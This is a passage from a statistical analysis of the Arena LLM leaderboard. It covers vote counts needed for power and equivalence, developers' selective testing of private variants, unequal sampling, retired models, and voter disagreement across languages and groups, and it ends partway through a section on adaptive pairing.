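Pooling works only if the indirect evidence agrees with direct comparisons. If A beats C more often than B does, but B usually beats A, adding more battles against C narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* calls this conflict between direct and indirect evidence "inconsistency". Head-to-head votes avoid the problem and are four times as efficient for the pair being compared. A developer testing whether a new version beats the old one should therefore run the two against each other, but a platform ranking hundreds of models has to rely on pooling.

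### Planning with a pilot

Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin, δ, and then calculating the number of votes the full study needs as 2.63/δ². If the pilot margin is below about 0.05, the full study will need about a thousand votes or more, and the researcher should consider using a curated set of prompts or reporting the comparison as underpowered. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, a margin of 0.06, so the full study needs 731 votes.

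Fifty votes are too few for such a precise plan. The 95% interval for the margin runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the number of votes needed could be as low as 67 or far above 731. Two equally good models would split 50 votes at least as unevenly as 28 to 22 about 48% of the time. Lee reports a strong correlation (0.93) between margins after the first 50 votes and final margins, but the final margins include those early votes. A set of mostly lopsided pairs will also produce a high correlation even if the order of the close ones is mostly noise.

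A pilot can still show that one model is far better, which makes a larger study unnecessary. For closer comparisons, it is safer to decide in advance what gap would matter and calculate the number of votes needed to detect it. Lee also suggests reporting the smallest margin a study could have detected, which is 1.62/√n for 90% power. With 500 decisive head-to-head votes, this is 0.073, or about 51 points.

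### When a test finds no difference

With few enough votes, a test would find no significant difference between almost any two models, so such a result doesn't show that they are equal. Lee wants researchers to report such results as underpowered, which is the most useful practical advice in the paper. Leaderboards encourage readers to treat the models as equal. Arena, for example, describes overlapping rank spreads as ties, although the data show only that the order is uncertain.

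Results can be reliable evidence for or against an improvement without a power analysis, and Lee goes too far in saying otherwise. Power analysis is mainly useful for planning how many votes to collect. After the votes are collected, the confidence interval shows which gaps the data have ruled out. An estimated gap of 4 ± 11 points rules out a 30-point lead whether or not anyone calculated the power beforehand.

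To show that models A and B are practically equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a gap too small to matter, say 10 points. The test must then reject two claims, that A is at least 10 points better and that A is at least 10 points worse, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10. For Carbon and Argon in mid-November, that interval ran from about −5 to +13, so the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

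Showing that two models are equivalent takes at least as many votes as detecting a difference between them. If the models are exactly equal, showing with 90% power that they are within 10 points of each other takes about 13,000 decisive head-to-head votes, slightly more than detecting a 10-point gap. If they are 5 points apart, showing the same thing takes about 41,000 votes, because the confidence interval will be centred near 5 and must still exclude 10.

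### Ranking many models at once

The calculations so far allow a 5% false-positive rate for each test. For the 45 pairs among ten models, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.26 standard errors. This multiplies the votes needed per pair by (3.26 + 1.28)² / 3.24², or about 2. For 20 models the factor is 2.3, and for all 427 models on the board, which form almost 91,000 pairs, it is only 3.8.

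Getting the whole order right takes more votes. If each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, the chance of separating all nine neighbouring pairs among ten models is only 39%. A 90% chance of separating all nine, with the correction for 45 tests, takes about 2.9 times the basic number of votes. For ten models spaced 10 points apart, that is about 37,000 decisive votes per neighbouring pair, or 335,000 in total. A balanced round robin with pooling takes the same 335,000 votes and compares all 45 pairs with equal precision.

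The models near the top of Arena's board are much closer together than that. In mid-November, 20 points separated the fourth-ranked model from the twentieth, an average of 1.25 points between adjacent models. If the true scores were evenly spaced at that distance, ranking just these 17 models with the same confidence would take about 35 million votes, nearly four times as many as the entire board has collected.

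## The view that selective testing and unequal sampling distort the scores

The calculations so far assume that the platform publishes whatever score a model gets. If a developer enters ten versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high. Its confidence interval won't reveal the problem, because it reflects only the scatter in that version's votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues made this the central point of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), a broad critique of the platform. They also objected that some companies' models receive far more votes than others' and that the platform retires models without notice. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, as they disclose in the paper.

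### How many variants developers tested

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The platform removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the researchers also wrote a script to sample about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025. In each battle, they asked both anonymous models who had trained them, then recorded the models' codenames.

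*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main text board. Another 16 Meta variants were on the board for image questions, bringing Meta's total to 43. Most of Meta's testing came just before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

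These counts are approximate. A script that covers 150 battles a day can miss variants, and a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. Several experimental systems run by the platform answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them. But miscounting a few variants wouldn't change the conclusion about Meta.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favoring any provider. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger labs submitted more because they built more. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

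LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does. A small lab could therefore have read the old rules without learning that this was allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, which could mean that those labs didn't know, didn't ask or had only one model to test. They have good evidence that developers used private testing very unequally, but no evidence that LMArena turned anyone away.

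### The best of several equal variants

If a developer submits several identical copies of a model, each score equals the true score plus a random error, so the copy with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. The highest score is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true score with two copies and 1.54 with ten.

The table converts these averages into Arena points for variants with 3,000 decisive votes each, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The last column shows how often the winner's 95% interval contains its true score.

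| Identical variants | Average overestimate in standard errors | In Arena points | Interval contains true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 28% |

The coverage falls because a single score has a 2.5% chance of landing more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The best of ten avoids this only if all ten do, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. With two copies, misses on the low side become very rare, but the extra misses on the high side exactly replace them, so the coverage doesn't change.

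Singh and colleagues calculate a larger effect, 17.7 points for 50 variants, because they multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N). This gives an upper limit on the average overestimate, which is about a quarter too high at N = 50. LMArena's simulation gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Ties probably account for most of the difference between that result and 14.3. Tang and colleagues found 30 to 40% ties in the platform's data, and at that rate 3,000 votes per variant give an average overestimate of 11 to 12 points.

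The two sides roughly agree on the size of the effect for identical variants but disagree about whether it matters. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform called the differences among 50 identical submissions "negligible". On the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 points was more than the gap between first and second place. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the same formula gives 17 points for the best of ten and 25 for the best of 50, before allowing for ties.

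### When the variants really differ

Developers seldom submit identical copies. They test versions with different training data or settings, some of which are better than others. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and e the standard error of each measurement. If c is the figure from the table (1.54 for ten variants), then the highest score exceeds the family's average by

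c × √(s² + e²).

On average, a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. For ten variants with s = 20 points and e = 6.3 points, the highest score is 32 points above the family's average, of which 29 points are real and 3 are luck. The overestimate is smaller than the 10 points for identical variants because a variant that is really better needs less luck to come first.

Singh and colleagues count the whole 32 points as bias. They write that the bias remains however many votes arrive, but the part that remains is the real difference between the chosen variant and the average one. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. That requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and they had no data on how much real variants differ. The paper's summary box gives a gain of 100 points for only ten variants, which would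 require a standard deviation of 65. The 100-point figure looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

The platform criticized that earlier simulation because the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen. In the version with the 50-point gain, the researchers generated battles and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them, but the result still depends on the spread they assumed.

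LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In its public reply, quoted by the news site The Decoder, it called helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is a fair answer to the charge of statistical bias but not to that of unfairness, because a company that submits one typical variant doesn't get the 29 points that its rival gains by choosing among ten. Singh and colleagues also simulated this kind of competition, and the weaker family of models ranked higher because its developer could pick the best of several variants.

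The public also benefits only if the developer releases the winning variant. In April 2025, the platform listed an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the platform described the listed version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticized Meta for not making this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

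### What fresh votes correct

Votes cast after a developer has chosen a variant are free of selection bias. If the platform discards the earlier votes, the published score loses its selection bias at once, but its confidence interval is wide until new votes accumulate. If the platform pools n old votes with m new ones, a fraction n/(n + m) of the bias remains. The table shows the result for the best of ten variants, each with 3,000 decisive votes before release.

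| Average effect in Arena points | Identical variants | Variants with s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Real advantage over the family's average | 0 | 29.3 |
| Luck at release | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Luck after 2,000 fresh votes | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Luck after 27,000 fresh votes | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Selection bias fades rather slowly when earlier votes are pooled with fresh ones, although LMArena maintained that it "quickly goes to zero" because users keep supplying fresh votes. For developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena proposed marking a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. A score that started with 3,000 votes would still have 60% of its initial bias by then. The remaining bias matters most in the weeks after a release, when the ranking gets the most attention.

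### The live test

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the platform that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of about ±21 each, and four other models ranked between them.

The gap between the two copies was 17 points, with a margin of ±30. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by at least 17 points about 27% of the time, so the result is ordinary random error. LMArena made the same point in its reply and complained that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which the current version includes. Even though the gap is random, a developer free to publish either score would publish the higher one, 1069.

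The researchers then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap has a margin of about ±34, so it is just large enough for a direct test to distinguish the two versions. This result overstates the evidence, because the paper describes these as "the extreme ends" of the scores the two versions obtained. Each experiment covers only one pair, so neither measures the average gain from private testing.

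### Unequal shares of votes

The platform doesn't show all models equally often. For each provider, Singh and colleagues recorded the highest share of sampled battles that a single model appeared in on one day. Google's highest share was 34%, when an unreleased model appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025. OpenAI's was also 34%, when GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on 28 February. The highest share for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%, or 5 of 151.

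These figures exaggerate the contrast because Google had dozens of chances to produce an unusually high daily share, while Reka had only one model. But chance can't explain most of a tenfold difference, and other Google models reached 21 to 25%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users.

Inverse weighting, described earlier, removes the effect of unequal sampling on the scores' expected values. It doesn't add data on rarely shown models, so their scores are still less precise.

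The stronger objection is that companies receive unequal amounts of data from the platform. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the platform sends to that model. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. If the other 119 models in the sample were proprietary, each received on average 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one.

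LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% on the platform and that a figure of 8.8% ignored open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' two groups add up to 38.6%, so much of this dispute is about what counts as open. The figures may also measure different things, because in a separate announcement LMArena described "over 40%" as the share of battles that include an open model. If 40.9% of battles included at least one and the pairing were random, open models would fill only 23% of the places.

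Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training three versions of a small Cohere model, with that data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mixture. They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the platform, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

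The paper's headline figure of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that a fixed set of prompts graded by a language model isn't the Arena, and the experiment contains no human votes. It also compares having plenty of Arena data with having none, although anyone can download some. The step from 30% to 70% Arena data is closer to the difference between two companies, and it added much less. Still, prompts recur on the platform, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Extra data plausibly helps a developer do better on Arena, but nobody has measured by how much.

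### Retired models and changing prompts

Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but the platform's public code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the rest silently deprecated and point out that this happened more often to open models. Including official retirements, about 88% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference. LMArena didn't dispute the lack of notice and promised to mark retired models clearly.

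Retiring a model can skew the ranking if people's prompts change afterwards. Suppose model X trailed model Y by 30 points before X was retired, and new model Z now leads Y by 10. The board puts Z 40 points ahead of X. If Y would lead X by only 5 points on today's prompts, Z's real lead over X is 15. New votes can't correct the error because X is no longer included in comparisons. The share of prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

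Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. When they retired D before the second task became common, B's score included its early wins over D but not the later losses it would have had, so it ranked too high. Model A ranked too low because it would have beaten D more often on the second task than on the first. The simulation shows how the distortion arises but doesn't measure its size on Arena, since B's advantage over D changes by more than 600 rating points between the tasks.

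Removing models could also split the leaderboard into groups whose models have never faced each other, in which case the votes can't show which group is better. The scores are all finite and unique only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, the researchers restricted which models could face each other, and the resulting scores put the bottom four in the wrong order.

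They don't show that Arena's own comparisons have ever split in this way. A thin connection is more likely than a complete break. If two groups share only 100 decisive votes between evenly matched models, the estimated gap between the groups has a margin of error of at least ±68 points. A correctly computed interval would include this uncertainty, but not an error caused by changing prompts.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used real votes to estimate how much the whole ranking depended on each model. They then deleted the most influential model and all its battles, and refitted the scores. In a public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes and 64 models, this removed 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places, and the top ten had five changes in membership. In the smaller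 MT-Bench dataset, deleting the most influential model removed 30% of the votes but changed no ranks. The best predictor of a model's influence was how well connected it was to the others.

The two rankings differed only slightly. The paper's measure of agreement between them fell by 0.030, which corresponds to about 29 reversed pairs out of 1,953. With an average of about 1,800 votes per model, typical intervals were around ±16 points, and many neighboring models must have been nearly tied. The researchers also deleted the model that mattered most, along with its past battles. When Arena retires a model, it stops collecting new votes but can keep the old ones. The result shows that ranks depend on which opponents are in the data, but it doesn't measure the effect of Arena's retirements.

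### The rules and the business in 2026

Arena has since made its rules more explicit but still allows private testing. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several unreleased variants, limited only by the system's capacity. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they can withdraw a variant at any time. But once testing of a public model starts, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

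If a developer releases a model after private testing, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't give a number or specify whether the earlier votes still count. A developer can also launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical and keep the model available for at least 30 days. These conditions were already in the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and they address the problem that arose with Llama 4.

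Every battle must include a public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model. Arena describes its sampling of public models as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. The April version gave extra sampling for new and leading models as an example, but the current version doesn't. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and directs readers of its changelog to updates on GitHub.

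Singh and colleagues called five changes urgent, and Arena has clearly adopted one of them, a public list of retired models. The other four were to publish every variant's score, cap the number of variants (at three at a time, for example), retire equal shares of open and proprietary models, and choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest. Arena's current policy contains none of these four.

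Arena now also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after launch. AI labs and other businesses pay for the service according to use. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, which makes the lack of limits on private testing more important. This is not evidence that any customer has bought a higher rank.

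### Which data would settle the dispute

The case against selective publication still holds, since both sides accept that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. The claims of a 100-point gain and a 112% improvement don't hold for Arena. It remains unknown how much selection has inflated actual scores, because only Arena and the developers know how the unpublished variants scored.

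Arena could settle this without revealing any company's secrets. For each released model, it would need to publish the number of variants tested, their scores and vote counts, and the chosen variant's results before and after release. If luck helped the chosen variants, their scores from votes cast after release alone would be lower on average than their scores before release. With 3,000 decisive votes before release and 3,000 after, the measured drop would have a standard error of about 9 points for one model but only 0.9 for the average of 100 models. Data on 100 models would therefore give 90% power to detect an average drop of 3 points.

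To measure the effects of sampling and retirement, researchers would need different data: every vote, with its date, the type of prompt, and the probability that the platform would show that pair of models. They could then refit the leaderboard using only recent prompts, or enter a few retired models in new battles and check whether their old scores still hold. Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check how it calculates the scores but not the selection that came before the calculation.

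## The view that voters differ too much for one ranking

Even if Arena published every vote and no developer could pick its best variant, each score would still be an average over people who want different things. Some researchers consider that average misleading. A narrow confidence interval means only that the average is estimated precisely, and two groups of voters may still rank the same two models in opposite orders.

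### A precise score that describes neither group

Suppose models A and B meet in 10,000 decisive votes, each from a different person. Sixty percent of the voters are in a group that picks A 75% of the time, and the rest are in a group that picks B 75% of the time. A wins 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% of the votes, which puts it 35 ± 7 Arena points ahead. But A leads by 191 points in the first group and trails by 191 in the second.

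The interval is correct. A randomly drawn voter picks A with a probability of 55%, so the votes vary just as they would if every voter had a 55% chance of picking A. The sandwich estimate therefore can't reveal the two groups, and more votes only narrow the interval around 35.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, add that a platform can average either voters' chances of picking a model or the sizes of their preferences in points, and the two averages can favor different models. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A by 174 points, which gives A a 73% chance of winning their votes, and 30% prefer B by 521 points, which leaves A a 5% chance. A wins about 53% of all votes and ranks first, but the average preference is 35 points in B's favor. The results differ because a strong preference counts fully in an average of points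 but can't push A's win chance below zero.

If each person votes only once, even an unlimited number of voters can't reveal the average gap. To estimate it, the platform would have to repeat the same comparison with the same person on the same task. This average isn't obviously the better target, though, because someone who picks B nineteen times out of twenty is consistent but may not care much which model answers.

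### The case from 89,000 Arena votes

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, make the broadest case against a single ranking. They analyzed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from a public Arena dataset covering 52 models and 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. (The abstract gives "nearly two-thirds".) They also fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings to 388 groups of votes, formed by language, language family, task and combinations of these. Model scores were much more spread out within language groups than in the global ranking, while task groups looked much like the global ranking. They conclude that the global ranking mixes groups that are internally consistent but disagree with each other, and that these groups differ mainly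 by language.

The cancelled votes are weak evidence that voters' preferences conflict. If every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring A to B, then 36 of every 100 votes would go to B and cancel 36 of A's, so 72% of votes would cancel. A 64% win chance corresponds to a gap of 100 points, and the 52 scores in the global fit span 277 points. If those scores were evenly spaced, 70 to 75% of votes would cancel even if all voters had identical preferences, with the exact figure depending on how ties are treated.

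Moondra and colleagues also call the top 50 models "statistically indistinguishable", which is wrong. They convert the 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's site in May 2026 to a win chance of 53%, but they use e where the Elo scale uses 10. The correct figure is 57%. In their own fit, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, which means a win chance of 82%. Even a small gap can be statistically detectable. If two models each have an interval of ±4 points, a 50-point gap between them is about 17 standard errors.

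### Small groups and wide spreads

The wide spreads within language groups may also be partly due to chance, because small groups tend to produce wide spreads. Moondra and colleagues included every group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes give each of 52 models about two battles. A model that wins both has no finite Bradley-Terry score, since raising its score always improves the fit. The abstract reports spreads "two orders of magnitudes" larger for language groups than for the global ranking. A spread 100 times as wide as 277 points would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1 between the best model and the worst, which no real set of votes could support.

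Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. With 1,000 decisive votes, each model appears in about 38, and its score has a standard error of about 56 points. If all 52 models were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would still typically be about 250 points apart, almost as far as in the global ranking.

As a control, Moondra and colleagues formed random groups of votes, which had much smaller spreads than the language groups. This would answer the objection if each random group were as small as the language group it was compared with, but they don't give the sizes. Their comparison of language with task has a similar weakness. Every prompt belongs to at least one of ten task categories, so a category has on average at least 8,900 decisive votes. A language has about 770 on average, and most have far fewer because English accounts for so many of the votes.

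They also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. With 51 adjustable scores and only 50 votes, a ranking can reproduce almost any set of results, so fitting those votes well is weak evidence that it will predict new ones.

The paper reports that five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least some minimum chance, such as 65%, and a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings covers it. Chance alone can produce coverage this high. If coin tosses decided the votes and five unrelated rankings each strongly favored one model in every pair, each ranking would cover half the votes. All five would miss only one vote in 32, so together they would cover 97%.

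The choice of rankings also suggests luck. At the 65% threshold, one of the paper's two selection methods picked the rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. It's hard to see why these would describe the English votes that make up much of the data. A convincing test would assign each vote to a ranking using only its language and task, then predict votes not used in the fit.

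### Better evidence of disagreement

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, came closer to such a test. They divided Arena votes by prompt language and looked for pairs of models whose order changed between languages. For the five most disputed pairs, two randomly drawn language groups disagreed on the order 42 to 47% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models would also swap places about half the time by chance.

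Khalaf and colleagues' second result is stronger. They looked for a "lottery", a mix of models with a fixed probability of using each, that would do as well as possible in the worst-served language group. For the average voter, the best choice was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On the 20% of votes they had held back, spreading the probability over several models raised the lowest win rate among the language groups and modestly reduced the win rate in the groups that were already doing best. Using several models would hardly help if every language group had the same favorite, so at least some of the differences between languages are real.

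Rankings also depend on the task, and more than the score spreads suggested. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) ranked ten models on Arena votes and let each model's score vary with the type of prompt. For complex coding prompts, Qwen-Max came second (95% interval 1 to 3) and Grok-4 came last (interval 10 to 10). For creative prompts, Grok-4 came first (interval 1 to 1) and Qwen-Max came ninth (interval 4 to 10). Random error is unlikely to explain a reversal that large.

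To study differences between voters, researchers need to know who is voting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, used it to recruit 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each participant chose a topic, held a conversation of at least three turns with two anonymous models at once, and then compared them. The study covered 28 models, and a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

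Some of this movement must be noise, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the 22 groups had similar numbers of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise should move ranks about equally for age, politics and ethnicity. It can't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large.

Differences between platforms may be larger than any of these. Magistral Medium finished just behind the top two in the Prolific study but last of 52 in Moondra and colleagues' global fit to Arena votes. The participants, conversation lengths and rival models all differed, so the cause is unclear. Rankings also vary by criterion. In the Prolific study, Grok 3 ranked second on reasoning and eighth on communication style.

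### Different electorates with identical results

A platform can compare languages or tasks because it records them. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show that the totals for each pair of models can't reveal groups the platform doesn't record. They describe two electorates choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different order, with the orders arranged so that every pair still splits 60 to 40 in the same direction.

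The Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking, from a down to f, for both electorates. In the first, the top three are the models that 40% of voters like least, and those voters' favorite, f, is ranked last. In the second, every voter's favorite is a, b or c, so the ranking works well for someone who tries only the top three. More votes wouldn't distinguish the two cases unless the platform could link several votes by the same person.

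Haghtalab and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such cases, taken from the theory of committee elections. A list of the top k models is "locally stable" if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of voters prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first electorate, 40% of voters prefer f to all of a, b and c. This exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so the list is not locally stable.

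They then tested how often a Bradley-Terry ranking fails by using Arena data on the 20 leading models to simulate voters whose preferences scattered around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. With little scatter, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed for the top four and the top five. With moderate scatter it failed only for the top five, and with wide scatter it never failed. Failures were therefore rare even though the simulation included disagreement by design. Some of that disagreement was probably noise, since the category rankings came from a limited number of votes.

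Their alternative builds the list in rounds, each time adding models for voters whom the earlier choices served badly. In the simulation, it met the standard at every list length. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, since up to about 16/k of voters could still prefer an outside model to a list of k models. For a top ten, that limit exceeds 100% of voters, so it rules out nothing. For a complete ranking, the limit rises to about 64/k.

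The method also needs many comparisons from each voter, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k. Aiyer and Shao note that in Arena's January 2024 data, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

### The cost of separate rankings

The simplest remedy is a separate leaderboard for each language or type of task. If n votes split equally into k groups, each group has n/k votes, and the standard error of a score becomes

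347/√(n/k) = √k × 347/√n.

Every interval is therefore √k times as wide. The table shows the effect for a model with 10,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents.

| Equal groups | Votes per group | 95% interval in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | ±7 |
| 2 | 5,000 | ±10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±22 |
| 50 | 200 | ±48 |

Keeping the interval at ±7 in each of ten equal groups takes ten times as many votes. Splitting the votes loses less precision where categories overlap, as Arena's task categories do, because one vote can count toward several leaderboards. Real groups also differ in size, so the largest group's ranking loses little precision, while the smallest group's may be almost useless.

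Showing that two groups disagree takes more votes than ranking models within one of them. If the groups are equal in size, the estimated gap between models A and B has twice the variance in each group that it has in the full sample, and the difference between the two groups' gaps has four times the variance. Detecting a 20-point difference between the groups therefore takes about 12,700 decisive head-to-head votes, compared with 3,200 for a 20-point gap in the full sample.

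Style adjustment, which Arena already uses, needs far fewer extra votes because it doesn't split the data. It adds terms for features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. With a single feature, the log-odds that A wins become

a − b + c × (A's length − B's length).

Arena estimates c from all the votes together and applies the same value to every voter. The adjustment can separate a general taste for long answers from other qualities. But if half the voters like long answers and the other half equally dislike them, c is near zero and the adjustment changes almost nothing.

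Prompt-dependent rankings go further by letting every model's score vary with the prompt. In their simplest form, each model has a baseline score plus an adjustment for each category, so a prompt that combines coding and mathematics receives both adjustments. Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculated rank intervals for ten models in each of ten categories. The average interval covered almost seven of the ten possible ranks. Their method therefore identifies a few clear specialists but leaves most of the order uncertain. It also assumes that adjustments add up, which matters for rare combinations of categories.

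Another way to reduce the number of votes needed is to assume that tasks resemble one another. In *Low Rank for Rank*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) arranged the scores of 30 models on ten tasks in a table and assumed that three abilities explain every score. Each task then needs only its own weights for the three abilities, which leaves 108 numbers to estimate instead of 290.

They tested the method on 81,150 Arena comparisons. With 2% of these, it reduced the error in identifying each task's five best models to 58%, from 65% with separate rankings. With 10%, the error fell from 43% to 36%. With half, separate rankings did slightly better, at 20% against 22%. That last comparison favors separate rankings because the researchers used separate fits to the full data as the correct answer. Pooling helps most where votes are scarce, but it can hide real differences between an unusual task and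 the others.

Petrova and colleagues used a more flexible compromise called partial pooling. Their method gives each AI model one overall score plus an adjustment for each group, and it shrinks adjustments that are based on little data. As with the scores of private variants, only part of an observed deviation is likely to be real. If the real differences between groups and the errors in measuring them are both typically 20 points, the method shrinks an observed deviation of 30 points to 15. A small group's ranking therefore stays close to the overall ranking until the group has enough votes to support a different one.

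### The case for a single average

An average is the right summary for some decisions. A company that must choose one default model for a varied public needs to know which model would win most often across all its users. Separate rankings for young and old users, or for coders and novelists, wouldn't be enough to make that choice, but they are more useful to someone who can send different prompts to different models.

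The overall score can also be the better estimate for a particular group. If a model has 1,000 decisive votes from one group, its score there has a standard error of about 11 points. The overall score has a very small error, so if the group's true score is only 5 points away from it, the overall score will usually be closer to that true score than the group's own estimate is. A separate ranking is worthwhile only when the real difference is larger than the error added by splitting the votes.

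Some models also do well almost everywhere. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the global fit by Moondra and colleagues and on all five criteria in the Prolific study, where Petrova and colleagues estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best model overall. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 ranked among the top five of ten models in every category that Avelar Menendez and colleagues examined, although most of those ranks were uncertain. A single ranking loses less information about these models than about specialists like Grok-4.

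The average does depend on who votes. In the example of the two groups, A leads by 35 points when 60% of voters belong to the first group and trails by 35 when 40% do. The confidence interval covers random variation within the existing mix of voters, not a change in the mix. Petrova and colleagues addressed this by weighting their results to match census data for the United States and Britain. Arena's public votes include the language of the prompt, so a company could reweight them to match the languages its customers use. It couldn't do the same for age or politics, because the public data don't include those details about voters.

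## Whether choosing pairs adaptively saves votes

A platform can't easily persuade more people to vote, but it decides which two models each visitor sees. If it stopped showing pairs whose order is already clear, it might tell the leading models apart sooner. Choosing each pair based on the votes so far is called adaptive pairing. Estimates of the votes saved range from about 5% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers measure different things.

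### The platform's 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues based their rule on confidence intervals. For each pair of models, the platform calculates how much one more vote would narrow the interval around that pair's win rate. It then draws the next pair by lottery, with chances proportional to these reductions. After n votes, one more reduces the standard error of a win rate p by

√(p(1 − p)/n) − √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)).

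Suppose voters have compared models A and B 100 times and models C and D 400 times, and the votes split evenly for both pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Standard error now | After one more vote | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
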